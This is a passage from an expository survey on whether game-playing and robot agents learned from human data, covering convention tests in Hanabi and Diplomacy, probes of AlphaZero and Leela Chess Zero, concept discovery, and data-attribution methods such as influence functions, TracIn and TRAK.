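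A high rate of agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (2021), Kantack, Cohen and colleagues built a Hanabi agent that weighs twelve factors suggested by human players, such as the chance that a card is playable. They tuned the weights by self-play, then tuned them again to match 376 decisions by a member of the team. The best version agreed with 64.2 percent of these decisions.

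Kantack and colleagues measured that figure on the same decisions they used for tuning, so agreement on new ones could be lower, and a different player might give a different result. The versions tuned only for self-play also agreed with many of the decisions, and they attribute this to the human-suggested factors. The larger problem for detecting copying is that the 376 decisions include moves any good player would make. A test of conventions would count only decisions where another move was equally good.

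### What happened in Diplomacy?

In Diplomacy without conversation, players submit their orders at the same time. One unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Allies therefore need to expect the same unit to attack and the same unit to support, and several arrangements may work equally well.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87 percent in 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. Unusual conventions did not hurt it there, because when one player's gain is the other's loss, every optimal strategy guarantees the same result, whatever the opponent is used to.

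The result was different in the seven-player game, where Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) had one agent play against six copies of another. A player's score is the square of its supply center count divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so equally good agents average 1/7, or 14.3 percent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, searches among moves suggested by a network trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU learned by self-play, but it started from human games and kept using a network trained on human data to suggest moves during training.

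| Agents compared | First agent alone against six of the second | Second agent alone against six of the first |
|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI-NPU and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA and a second run of DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

If one agent is stronger, it should score above 14.3 percent when it plays alone against six copies of the other, and the weaker agent should score below that when it is alone. HumanDNVI-NPU and SearchBot fit this pattern. In the other three comparisons, whichever agent was alone did badly, probably because the six copies support each other according to conventions that the lone agent doesn't share. In game theory terms, each group has reached a different equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

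The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random seeds, so chance apparently decides which equilibrium self-play reaches. The argument from conventions depends on this. However, Bakhtin and colleagues did not separate the effects of clashing conventions from those of unfamiliar positions, and unfamiliar positions caused much of the trouble in Overcooked. An agent's strength can also hide a mismatch in conventions. DORA scored 22.8 percent when it played alone against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people.

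Later agents stayed closer to human play. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL, their search with a KL penalty for departing from human play, in games among a random mix of agents. It scored 32.9 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9 percent for imitation alone. They also found that DORA's most probable orders matched those of human players only 29.1 percent of the time. HumanDNVI-NPU's matched only 37.8 percent of the time, even though it had started from human games.

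Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into self-play training to produce Diplodocus, an agent that models the other players as a mixture of types, some close to human play and others more focused on winning. It usually chooses its own moves with only a weak penalty for departing from human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 percent, an agent trained to play against human imitators averaged 23 percent, and DORA averaged 13 percent. Each of the four agents played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 to 4 points.

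These scores suggest that modeling human play helps an agent among people, but they don't show any particular convention that Diplodocus copied. Researchers could look for positions where two ways of arranging an attack are equally good but people nearly always choose the same one. Diplodocus should choose the human arrangement more often than separately trained DORAs do. Since Diplodocus is known to have learned from human games, this test would also show how well the method detects copying.

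### Where does the method stop working?

We can learn little from this method about most strategies in Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, because those strategies help an agent win whether or not anybody else uses them. Competitive games do contain some choices between equally good options. For example, the four corners of a Go board are equivalent, and by custom players make the first move in the upper right. But Go programs usually train on rotated and reflected copies of each position, which removes this custom from the data.

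A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because an agent can lose conventions it once copied. In the 2022 Diplomacy study, an agent first trained to imitate people drifted away from human play during self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues found that Hanabi agents that also started from imitation became weak or incompatible with people when they trained without a penalty. Saved copies from early in training could show whether such an agent once followed the human convention.

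Even a convincing match shows only that the convention came from people, not that everything built on it did. An agent may learn to drive on the left from people and still work out for itself how to get through a busy junction.

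## Can probes of a network show where its knowledge came from?

Most of the evidence so far concerns agents' behavior, such as their moves, conventions and scores. Researchers can also use probes to look inside a network, where they might find human ideas left by training on human games even when the agent's moves show no sign of them. But finding a human concept there is poor evidence that it came from people, because researchers have also found many human chess concepts in a network that was never trained on human games.

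### How does a probe work?

When a network receives a position, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. A linear probe tries to compute some quantity, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, as a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations. Researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b, without changing the network, until the probe gives the right answer on as many positions as possible.

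McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by self-play. Each layer they probed has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily pick up accidental patterns. To prevent this, they added a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. They then scored each probe on positions it had not seen:

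r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and 90 percent correct scores 0.8.

A probe's high score on a later layer means little without the score of a similar probe on the inputs, because a network cannot add information about the position, only make it easier to read. In the game with ten counters, suppose the concept is "the pile is a multiple of four" and the network receives the pile size as a single number. A probe that only weights and adds its inputs cannot use that number to separate four and eight from all the other sizes, so if such a probe succeeds on a later layer, the network must have computed part of the answer. But if the network has ten inputs, one for each pile size, a probe can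 read the answer from the inputs by giving weight only to four and eight. Its success on a later layer would then show nothing about what the network learned.

For this reason, McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw input. As another control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, which the probes should fail to do. Other researchers run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, because even an untrained network can mix its inputs in ways that help a probe.

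A probe that passes these controls may still be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept, and the network may not use the information at all. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's moves change.

### Which human concepts did AlphaZero develop?

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with formulas written by people. The formulas measure factors such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure. They computed all of these for positions from 100,000 recorded games and probed AlphaZero's layers at many points in a million-step training run.

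| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Hardly readable at first, improves after 16,000 steps, r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | Readability rises throughout the network |
| Threats in general | In a well-trained network, readability peaks in an early layer and then falls sharply |
| Number of each side's pieces | Easy to read everywhere, including from the input |
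| Number of pawns on the same color of square as a bishop | Hard to read everywhere |

When a linear probe reads a concept less accurately in later layers, the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form the probe cannot read. A researcher who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had never represented the concept.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations from the human concepts. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the best weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Before seeing these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, noticed a similar order in games between saved copies of AlphaZero. The copy from 32,000 steps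 handled material well, while the copy from 64,000 was better at judging attacks on the king. Human beginners also start with material, so a humanlike order of learning doesn't require human data.

The journal version of the study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), adds that nothing in the training objective encouraged humanlike play. AlphaZero therefore rediscovered these concepts. Finding that an agent of unknown history represents king safety hardly changes the odds that it learned from people, because a similar agent trained from scratch would probably represent it too.

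A mismatch with human concepts is no clearer evidence of where a network's knowledge came from. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 positions where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out exchanges of pieces before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's network does. The two programs differed because they search differently, not because one had more human data.

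### Are opening preferences more revealing?

Chess openings include some choices that resemble the arbitrary conventions of cooperative games. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main replies that are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random seeds and recorded how likely the finished network was to choose each one:

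| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defense) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

People long preferred the pawn move and considered the Berlin defense slightly worse, until Kramnik made the Berlin fashionable. Suppose an agent trained on older human games would always prefer the pawn move, and a self-taught agent would prefer it half the time. An agent's preference for the pawn move then raises the probability that it learned from people from 50 percent to 67 percent. This is better evidence than an agent matching a professional's move in Go, though four runs give only a rough idea of what self-taught agents do.

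By contrast, the concept probes gave very similar results when McGrath and colleagues repeated them on a second training run, which makes these probes less useful for detecting human influence.

AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied during training, while people's became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 0 means that everybody plays the same move and 4.32 means that all 20 legal moves are equally common. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly all recorded games began with the king's pawn moving two squares, and the variety was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had grown to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's variety fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training to between 2.76 and 3.02 after a million steps. An agent that began by imitating people would start with their narrow preferences, so its earliest saved copies would be easy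 to tell from AlphaZero's. The finished agents might be much harder to tell apart.

Broad statistics of play are little help in identifying where an agent's knowledge came from. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often positions occurred in games by self-taught agents. The counts followed Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common position occurs roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. Human chess and Go games also follow this law, as did the Connect Four and Pentago games they generated with random moves. The pattern seems to come from the way games branch, not from human habits.

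### Do networks trained on human games differ inside?

AlphaZero shows that human concepts can appear without human games, but it doesn't show whether human games would have left additional traces. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compared two Go networks. One learned by imitation from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, learned by reinforcement learning in a similar way to AlphaGo Zero.

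The researchers used the words of human teachers instead of formulas. They collected 458,182 comments on 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website where volunteers commented on the games of weaker players. They then trained probes to predict, from a network's activations in a position, whether the comment on that position contained a particular word. They tested 30 Go terms and, as a control, 60 other words.

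A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random one whose comment does not, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Word | Meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
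| Eye | Empty space surrounded by a group | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | Excessively aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Force | To require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. Go terms were easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a copy with random weights.

Although joseki come from human professionals, the word was equally predictable from both networks. But the probe may not have detected any particular sequence. Teachers probably mention joseki mostly near the start of a game, when the board has few stones. Almost any Go network's activations would show how full the board is. "Fuseki", which means the opening, had nearly the same scores as "joseki". Even "opponents", one of the control words, scored 0.85 and 0.89.

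The differences for ko, eye and overplay also do not show that self-play teaches these ideas better. The imitation network received explicit information about ko and about the empty points next to each group, while ELF OpenGo received a partial history of the game. The networks also had different designs, and ELF OpenGo was a much stronger player. Tomlin and colleagues mention the differences in inputs and playing strength as possible explanations.

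A fairer experiment would train several pairs of networks with the same design and inputs, stop them at similar playing strengths, and vary only whether they learned from human games. If a concept were consistently easier to read from the networks that did, the games would be the likely cause. This still wouldn't show that any strategy depended on the human games, because a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. The self-taught network may also hold the same information in a form that the probe misses.

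The best concepts for such a test would help a network predict people's moves but not win. If a network learns from players of many ranks, it can predict their moves better by recognizing from the position how strong they are. Recognizing this wouldn't help a self-taught network win. A probe could still read some information about rank from a self-taught network, because weak players leave their stones in bad places. But if a probe could read players' ranks much more accurately from one agent than from several otherwise matched self-taught agents, that agent probably learned from people. Researchers still wouldn't know which of its strategies came from them.

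### How did researchers search for concepts that people lack?

A probe trained on human concepts cannot find an idea that has no human name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero without human labels, then checked whether those concepts were present in human games. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

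To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart and kept only positions where the two chose different moves. For each position, they used AlphaZero's tree search to generate examples of the line of play it chose and worse lines it rejected.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the activations of one layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. It should be at least as high along the chosen line as along a rejected one. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the two lines, the problem is to

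minimize Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

If the chosen line works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The problem also needs a rule to exclude v = 0, which satisfies every inequality with an objective value of zero. One option is to require the two sides to differ by at least 1.

Suppose a layer has three activations, with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) on the rejected one. The first activation is the same on both, so it can't help tell them apart. A weight of 2 on the second produces a difference of 1. Using only the third would take a weight of −10 to produce the same difference. The solution with the smallest total weight is therefore (0, 2, 0), which ignores two of the three activations. Real layers have thousands of activations and many inequalities, but the problem is convex, so a solution that is the best among its neighbors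 is also the best overall.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or applied only to one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was teachable. They found new positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions, trained it to match the final version on some of them, and tested it on the others. Training the same copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

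The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues sampled 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, ran all of them through AlphaZero, and recorded the activations. For each set, a standard technique called singular value decomposition produced a list of perpendicular directions that together describe the activations. Call the directions from human games uʰ and those from AlphaZero's games uᵃ. The novelty score of a concept is

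min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢ uᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢ uᵢᵃ‖²

where both sums use k directions and the coefficients β and γ make each approximation as close as possible. The score is the error that remains when human games are used to describe the concept, minus the error that remains with AlphaZero's games. It is positive if AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

For example, let v be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If human games give the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), combining those directions can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If AlphaZero's games give (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), combining those reproduces v exactly, so the novelty score is 0.64.

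Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Fewer than 2 percent of concepts passed both filters.

### Could grandmasters learn the concepts?

Four grandmasters took part in the study: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

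| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 percent to 47 percent. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small for results with eight increases, three ties and two decreases that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the 13 concepts count as independent observations, the standard error is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is reasonable evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

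The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange, AlphaZero-like moves in general. They could test this by having other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they had the earlier copy of AlphaZero do.

Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, the concepts may not have been entirely new to chess. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. Schut and colleagues write that people already provoke weaknesses like this, and that the potentially novel part is combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice. Whether that combination counts as a new concept depends on how broadly one defines a concept, as with unusual moves in Go.

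### What does the novelty filter measure?

The method assumes that a single direction in a layer can represent a concept. Schut and colleagues tested this assumption on concepts that people had already labeled. At the layer they used most, the inequalities held in new positions 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92 percent for strategic themes, but only 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. The method could therefore miss a complicated new idea or capture it only roughly.

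They also tested whether AlphaZero uses such directions. When they pushed its activations along the vector for a known strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that those directions influence its moves, but the test did not cover the newly discovered concepts.

The choice of human games also matters. A sample of 17,184 positions would fill only about 200 complete games, so it could easily miss an idea that people use in one rare opening. Recent games could cause the opposite error, as in Go. If grandmasters had already adopted an idea from AlphaZero, the filter might reject it as human.

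Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with human games by running both through AlphaZero's own network. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 independent directions and human games filled 7,857, although human games filled slightly more at the input. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new. But the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may represent familiar kinds of positions in more detail. Repeating the comparison with a network trained on human games would help test this. If human games then filled more directions, much of the difference would come from the games each network was trained on.

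The filter is meant to separate novel concepts from rediscovered ones, and it does not measure where a concept came from. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it found all of these concepts through self-play, including those the filter rejected as too human.

If an agent did learn from people, it could have either copied a rejected concept from them or rediscovered it through its own search. An accepted concept could still depend on human data. For example, the agent might find the winning move from nine counters only by building on a trick it copied. Researchers would have to retrain the agent without the human games to find out.

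### Does a network remember a good move or work it out?

Probes are more useful for telling whether a network recognizes a good move from patterns it learned in training or works the move out during play. A move worked out during play need not have appeared in human games or in self-play, because training only had to supply the ability to calculate. This complicates the case of move 37, since even a network that favors the move without tree search may be looking ahead internally.

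Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that one chess network looks ahead. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search turned off. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has a single winning move, followed by the opponent's best reply and then the player's follow-up. A probe of the network's activations before the winning move identified the square where the follow-up would land 92 percent of the time. Probing a copy of the network with random weights identified the square only 15 percent of the time.

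Jenner and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original. Copying the activations for the follow-up move's landing square in one of the later layers typically had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the winning move from 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

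A single number in the network carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the square of the winning move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less.

These results are hard to explain if the network only matches patterns in the current position. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so the network may rely on stored patterns for most ordinary moves. They also didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines.

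Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that a chess network looks ahead. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz could read some information about moves as far as the seventh, counting both players' moves, from the network's activations, though accuracy fell for later moves. The mechanism varied considerably with the type of position. The opponent's replies were also readable, but interfering with their squares had no clear effect when those squares played no other part in the line, so the network may not use this information directly.

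A network can also work out the right move and then play another one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solved but the final output got wrong. The look-ahead still seemed to work on these puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles the network solved. Interfering with the look-ahead also still made the correct move less likely.

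The solution to 87 percent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favored safe play. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had gotten wrong.

They also checked whether the training method itself had favored caution. Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search, so they ran that search on the same puzzles. On average, 93 percent of the search's simulations went to the correct move. The network had apparently learned a cautious strategy that works in most positions and applied it to rare ones where it fails.

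Leela's training games came from self-play, so it must have developed its reluctance to give up pieces without copying anyone. If it had learned from human games, this habit would look clearly inherited, since people share it.

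## Can a behavior be traced to particular human examples?

Researchers can use data attribution to try to identify which of the human games an agent learned from made it play the way it does. They estimate how the probability of a chosen action would differ if the agent had trained without some of those games.

### What happens when researchers leave games out?

The simplest case is a policy that copies the frequencies in its human data. Suppose people use a certain trick in 3 of 100 recorded games, so the policy uses it 3 percent of the time. Removing one of those three games from the data lowers the probability to 2/99, or 2.02 percent, and removing all three lowers it to zero. Removing one of the other 97 games instead raises it to 3.03 percent.

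Retraining the agent without some of the games, known as leave-out retraining, is the most reliable form of attribution. But each question requires several new training runs, and 100 games can form about 10^30 different groups to leave out.

Most researchers therefore score one example at a time and add up the scores to predict the effect of a group. This works well for the copying policy. Each of the three games scores 0.98 percentage points, so together they account for 2.94 of the 3 points.

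The sum fails when the agent does not respond in proportion to the data. Suppose the agent then practices, and masters the trick only if it starts out using it at least 1 percent of the time. With one of the three games removed, it starts at 2.02 percent, and with two removed, at 1/98, or 1.02 percent, so it masters the trick in both cases. With all three removed, it never does. Leaving out one game at a time therefore gives every game a score of zero, although the agent owes the trick entirely to the three together.

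Large datasets have a similar problem even when the scores add up. If the trick appears in 3,000 of 100,000 games, leaving out one of those 3,000 changes its probability by about 0.001 percentage points. For a neural network, the random differences between two training runs would probably hide such a small change.

### How can researchers estimate influence without retraining?

The usual shortcuts rely on gradients. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change with a small increase in each of the network's weights. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how far the trained weights would move if one example were missing. If f is the probability of the chosen action, L(zᵢ) is the training loss on example zᵢ, and n is the number of examples, then

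change in f without zᵢ ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse matters because removing a training example moves the weights further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The copying policy has a single weight, p = 0.03. The gradient of f is 1, the gradient of the loss on a game with the trick is −1/p = −33.3, and H is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 34.4. The formula gives a change of −0.0097, so it predicts 2.03 percent, compared with the true value of 2.02 percent.

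The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence functions often approximate something other than the result of retraining without a given example.

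TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run itself. A training step on one example also changes the loss on other examples. If z is a demonstration and z′ is the action to explain, a step of size η on z lowers the loss on z′ by about η times the product of their gradients. Adding up all the steps that used z gives

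TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(wₜ, z′) · ∇L(wₜ, z)

where wₜ are the weights at step t. The score is positive if training on z made the action more likely. Since nobody stores the weights at every step, researchers normally use a few saved copies of the network, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns can make the estimates less accurate.

Influence functions estimate what would have happened without a demonstration, while TracIn measures what the demonstration did in the run that took place. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies of a demonstration probably changes nothing, even if the copies matter together. TracIn would give each copy some credit, but it would also credit a demonstration for a trick that the agent would have found anyway.

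Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tried to get closer to the results of retraining at a reasonable cost. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the network near its final weights by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of such a model.
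4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Shrink all the scores toward zero, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The last step assumes that each prediction depends on only a few examples. That is often true for image classifiers, but if thousands of games each contributed a little to a strategy, this step could remove the evidence.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK's scores by using them to predict how networks would behave after training on random halves of the data. For a standard set of small images, predictions made using 100 networks had a rank correlation of about 0.36 with the actual results, where 1 would be perfect. They also compared several methods with scores fitted to the results of retraining many networks. TRAK's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with these fitted scores, while those from influence functions and TracIn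 had correlations of 0.03 and 0.00. TRAK was clearly the best of the methods that need little compute, but its score for a single example is only a rough guide.

| Method | What it requires | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out retraining | New training runs for every group | Enough runs to average out chance |
| Influence functions | One network, a gradient for every example, an approximate inverse Hessian | Training reached a minimum, and leaving out an example moves the weights only slightly |
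| TracIn | Gradients for every example at several saved copies | Training steps are small, and the saved copies represent the steps between them |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients from several networks | The network is nearly linear around its final weights |

All four methods, as described here, also assume that leaving out a demonstration does not change the rest of the data, which is false once an agent learns from its own games.

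### Which recordings shaped an agent's decisions?

Offline reinforcement learning satisfies that assumption, because the agent learns from rewards in a fixed set of recordings and never plays during training. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues used leave-out retraining on such agents in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023). To deal with redundancy, they grouped similar recordings into clusters and removed a whole cluster at a time. After each removal, they retrained the agent from the same starting weights, and they checked which removals changed its action the most. If several tied, they chose the cluster whose removal altered the dataset least.

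In one study, researchers sorted 60 recordings from a small maze with lava into ten clusters. Removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 percent of states, and three clusters accounted for all the decisions they examined. Some of the recordings behind a decision never passed near the square where the agent made it. This is plausible because a recording of a distant goal can affect which way the agent should turn.

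The results for the Atari game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight clusters produced an agent that chose a different action in 90 to 94 percent of states. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree about 94 percent of the time. The differences are probably so large because almost any change to the training data changes the agent's moment-to-moment choices, rather than because every cluster mattered that much. Removing random groups of the same size would show how much of the change was due to the clusters.

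Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people to choose the recording that best explained an action, and 70 percent of the time the participants picked one that the method had selected. This makes the explanations plausible to people but does not show that the recordings caused the action. A replication by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, partly confirmed the claims about the agents but could not support the claim about human judgment.

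The maze recordings came from other trained agents, so these experiments show how to trace a decision to recordings but not to people. A single recording can also contain several behaviors, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments instead.

### What have researchers learned from robots?

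Robots are a better test of human influence, because many learn by imitating people who guide them through a task. A robot's behavior is easiest to trace when it replays what it saw. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. The robot almost exactly replayed one of the 30 movements every time, even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog, so the source of each movement is obvious. But had that demonstration been missing from the training data, the robot would probably have replayed a neighboring one, so no single demonstration explains why it grasps cups at all.

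Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used influence functions in *CUPID* to trace less literal copying. They ran the trained robot and estimated how much each demonstration had raised or lowered the probability of every action the robot took. They added these influences for successful attempts, subtracted them for failed ones, and averaged over all attempts to estimate how much each demonstration helps the robot succeed. The per-action estimates are more useful for tracing where a behavior came from, because a demonstration can be the source of a bad habit as easily as a good one.

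In one task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin into place. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. A policy that matched these frequencies would pick up the bin a third of the time, but the trained robot always slid it. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, and sliding failed every time. After they used the scores to rebalance the demonstrations and retrained the robot, it picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. Someone who had only watched the robot before and after retraining might think it had invented a strategy, but people had already shown that strategy in the original demonstrations.

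Their simulated tasks differed greatly in redundancy. For lifting an object, about 15 percent of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. In another task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a good deal of redundancy in the 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks used to train a much larger robot model, with billions of weights. Average success was 29.4 percent with all the demonstrations, 30.3 percent with the best-scoring half and 31.2 percent with the best-scoring tenth. Random selection also helped. So most of the demonstrations could be removed, but only because others could take their place. Xu and colleagues also cut the computing time needed to calculate influence from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26, which makes such studies practical for large models.

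Attribution scores for robots are not yet very stable. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, used several methods to choose the 45 most useful demonstrations for a task, then repeated this with a different random seed. For methods that train a network to estimate influence, the two selections shared roughly 26 to 32 of the 45 demonstrations. They also found that QoQ, the method from *Quality over Quantity* (2026), did no better than random selection in one of their main tests, although its developers had reported consistent gains. Jeong and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but a disagreement this large is a reason not to rely on a single ranking.

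They also show why similarity is a poor substitute for influence. In a simple linear policy, the product of two examples' gradients splits into two parts:

(similarity of the situations) × (agreement of the errors)

Training on a demonstration corrects the policy's error, which is the difference between what the policy would do and what the person did. If two situations look alike but need opposite corrections, training on one makes the policy worse at the other. In one test, a training step on a similar-looking demonstration raised the loss on the target task by 12 percent, while a step on a less similar one lowered it by 18 percent. When the task was to put a book in the back compartment of a caddy, a method based on visual similarity selected 23 demonstrations that put it in the front.

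The robot studies mostly aim to choose better training data, but the table of scores in *TUCO* (2026) is more useful for tracing a behavior's origin. Each score estimates how much one demonstration raises the probability of one of the robot's recorded attempts. Researchers could group the attempts by strategy and see whether different demonstrations support each strategy.

### Does similar text show where a language model learned something?

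Language models learn from far more human examples than robots do, so it is tempting to search the training text for something that resembles an answer. Park and colleagues tested whether such a search finds the real causes. They trained a small language model on short texts and picked 50 questions that it answered correctly afterward. They then removed different sets of texts and retrained the model:

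| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Those most similar to the questions | 10% |
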